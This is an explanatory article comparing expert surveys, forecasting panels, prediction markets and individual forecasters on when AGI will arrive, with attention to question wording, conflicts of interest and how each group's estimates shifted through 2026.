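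Each researcher answered one of two questions about human-level AI. The first defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second asks when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability. The figures for the first three surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and those for the last come from Portfolio.

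| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 56-year gap in the last row is very odd. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists, but they point out two differences in how they asked. They told people to assume that science continues without a major disruption only in the "tasks" question. Before the "occupations" question, they asked people to predict when four particular jobs, such as surgeon, would be automated, and then to name a job they thought would be among the last to go. People who have just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date.

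A smaller difference in wording also changed the forecasts a lot. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of each milestone. The other half gave the chance that each milestone would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 or 50. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34.

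The 2042 date therefore seems a poor guide to what researchers believe. The change between surveys is more informative because the wording stayed almost the same. The date for tasks moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was released, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Both questions also include physical work, so researchers who expect robotics to progress slowly would give an earlier date for AGI, which only has to match people at cognitive work.

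### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same group of people every month and introduced the project in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The group includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), also from the institute, reports when they expected AGI to arrive, based on answers they gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

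The panel's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, over half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then estimated the year in which this would happen if it did.

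The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree this century, with a median year of 2050 if it does. Superforecasters gave 80% and 2047. The 2050 figure, often quoted as the forecast, leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. On the same condition, experts gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

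The same experts' forecasts about programming suggest that they expected progress to slow sharply. When the survey began, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% reliability on METR's measure. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, but gave only a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours by then would mean a doubling every two and a half to three years.

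Someone who thinks current methods will soon stop producing progress might expect this, but it could also mean that people answered the two questions separately without comparing them. The published dates don't show which explanation is right, and people can give similar dates for different reasons. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions, but their written explanations differed greatly. Some attributed the data centre boom to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue substantially.

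A model came close to the experts' year-end figure of 3.4 hours before the survey had closed. On 8 May, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

### Prediction markets and Metaculus

TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) collects estimates from early 2026. Forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. People betting money on Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, and those on Polymarket, a similar site, gave AGI a 9% chance by 2027. These figures predate GPT-6 Astra and most of the year's mathematical results, so they may be well out of date. TechBullion also misreports the 2023 AI Impacts result as 2040 instead of 2047, so its other numbers may also contain errors.

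Kalshi's 40% for one company is higher than the roughly 30% that Metaculus implied for the whole world by 2030. Either the traders disagreed with the Metaculus forecasters or they were betting on an easier standard.

Metaculus's best-known AGI question requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on set tests of knowledge and programming. A system could do nearly all office work and still fail because it couldn't assemble the car. It could also pass every test without being able to learn a new job over several months.

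A different problem with a market on whether OpenAI has achieved AGI is that somebody has to decide the answer. If the rules require a formal announcement, traders are partly betting on what OpenAI will choose to say. Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" came close to such an announcement, but the launch materials contained no formal claim that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

These questions have flawed rules but are still useful, because readers can look up what a Metaculus forecast refers to and adjust for the model-car requirement if they think robots will be late. They can't do this with a prediction that has no definition. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, makes this complaint about the *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October. The last of its nine predictions for the next 12 months is just "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions each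 year, but it is hard to see how he will grade this one. Of the ten from the year before, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

### Forecasters who changed their minds in 2026

Shane Legg's forecasts have all been for minimal AGI, which should arrive well before the system in the expert panel's question. In December 2025, he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, or in roughly two years, according to The Decoder. In September 2026, he was still "comfortable" with that figure, CNA reported. On 25 November, he put the chance before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

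The change is bigger than the 15-point rise makes it look, because a year had passed. Suppose Legg's forecast in December 2025 was a 50% chance of minimal AGI by the end of 2027, with the same chance each month that it would arrive if it hadn't already. After almost a year without it, the chance for the remaining 13 months should have fallen to about 30%. His new forecast was more than double that. The change is smaller if he had always expected most of the chance to fall in 2027.

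FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks well-known forecasters who have published at least two precise forecasts for roughly the same milestone, the automation of most purely cognitive work. Between 2023 and 2025, most moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved them later, including Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

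FutureSearch credits the rapid progress of Anthropic's models for the latest shift. It also warns that good forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will change their minds, because if they could, they should make the change now. By that standard, anyone who feels sure that the next update will bring AGI closer should already have an earlier date. The reversal in 2025 is a reason not to be too sure which way the next update will go.

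Among the people and groups with comparable forecasts, Hassabis moved furthest in 2026, by about four years. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland each moved their dates for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier in one update. The expert panel changed much less. Its members rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Among those who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel had not asked for AGI dates in this form before, so those can't be compared with earlier answers.

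Forecasters have mostly cited better agents and faster growth in the length of tasks that models can do. None of them said that anyone had found a missing idea. They may have decided that no idea is missing, or that AI will help find the missing idea quickly, and a forecast date alone doesn't show which. A survey could distinguish these views by also asking when people would expect AGI if nobody discovered anything as new as the transformer or reasoning training.

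### How much to trust each group

| Group | When asked | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Every task, including physical ones | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI under the question's rules | 2033 |
| Panel experts | April to May 2026 | Top professionals in every non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |
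| Panel superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Cybernews researchers | October 2026 | A well-trained person, on many intellectual tasks | 2029 to 2031 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | A typical person, on cognitive tasks | Before 2028 |

*For Cybernews, the date comes from the median respondent, who answered three to five years.*

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes from a similar comparison that each group of experts has different weaknesses. The most obvious is company leaders' conflict of interest, since their predictions, as Fortune notes, help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that people don't take tobacco executives seriously on the safety of tobacco. Some of the company leaders' predictions have also failed. According to TechBullion, Elon Musk predicted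 AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026.

However, their recent record is better than this suggests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Todd says he underestimated progress too. He has argued publicly for taking early dates seriously, so he is not a neutral judge, but anyone can check the forecasts he scores.

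People who forecast AI progress accurately over 18 months may not be accurate about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 about equally well, and the later-timeline group's small advantage was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether progress on benchmarks will ever lead to a system that can do a whole job.

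Unlike company leaders, many academics work far from the strongest models. The AI Impacts sample probably includes too few people from leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. In response to other complaints, AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that a response rate of about 10% is normal for a survey sent to 20,000 people. It adds that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and expected human-level AI earlier, so correcting for this would make the forecast date earlier. The group concedes that its estimates are rough, but argues that policymakers have to act on somebody's guess about the future.

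Interviews capture some of what the surveys miss. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a researcher at a leading laboratory assumes for planning purposes that the length of tasks AI can complete will keep doubling every four months. At that pace, it would reach a 40-hour working week after five more doublings, or 20 months. The interviews also include a request for a different milestone, an AI that proposes a new idea for training models after pretraining and shows that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. This would come closer to a breakthrough than completing 40-hour tasks, which would extend an existing trend.

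Another weakness is that these forecasts are old. The AAAI and AI Impacts respondents answered before most reasoning models existed, and even the expert panel gave its AGI dates before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI a 30% chance of solving any of these problems by 2040, while another quarter gave 81%. AI solved one 14 years before that deadline. One surprise can't show that a 30% forecast was unreasonable, but it fits the pattern that Todd found.

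But new models can't explain the whole spread of dates. The panel answered in spring 2026, when agents were already improving quickly, and still put AGI around 2050. Its definition requires a system to beat top professionals in every non-physical job, and half of a large panel has to agree that it does. AI Impacts could measure the effect of 2026 on forecasts more accurately by running its survey a fifth time, since it has used the same wording for ten years.
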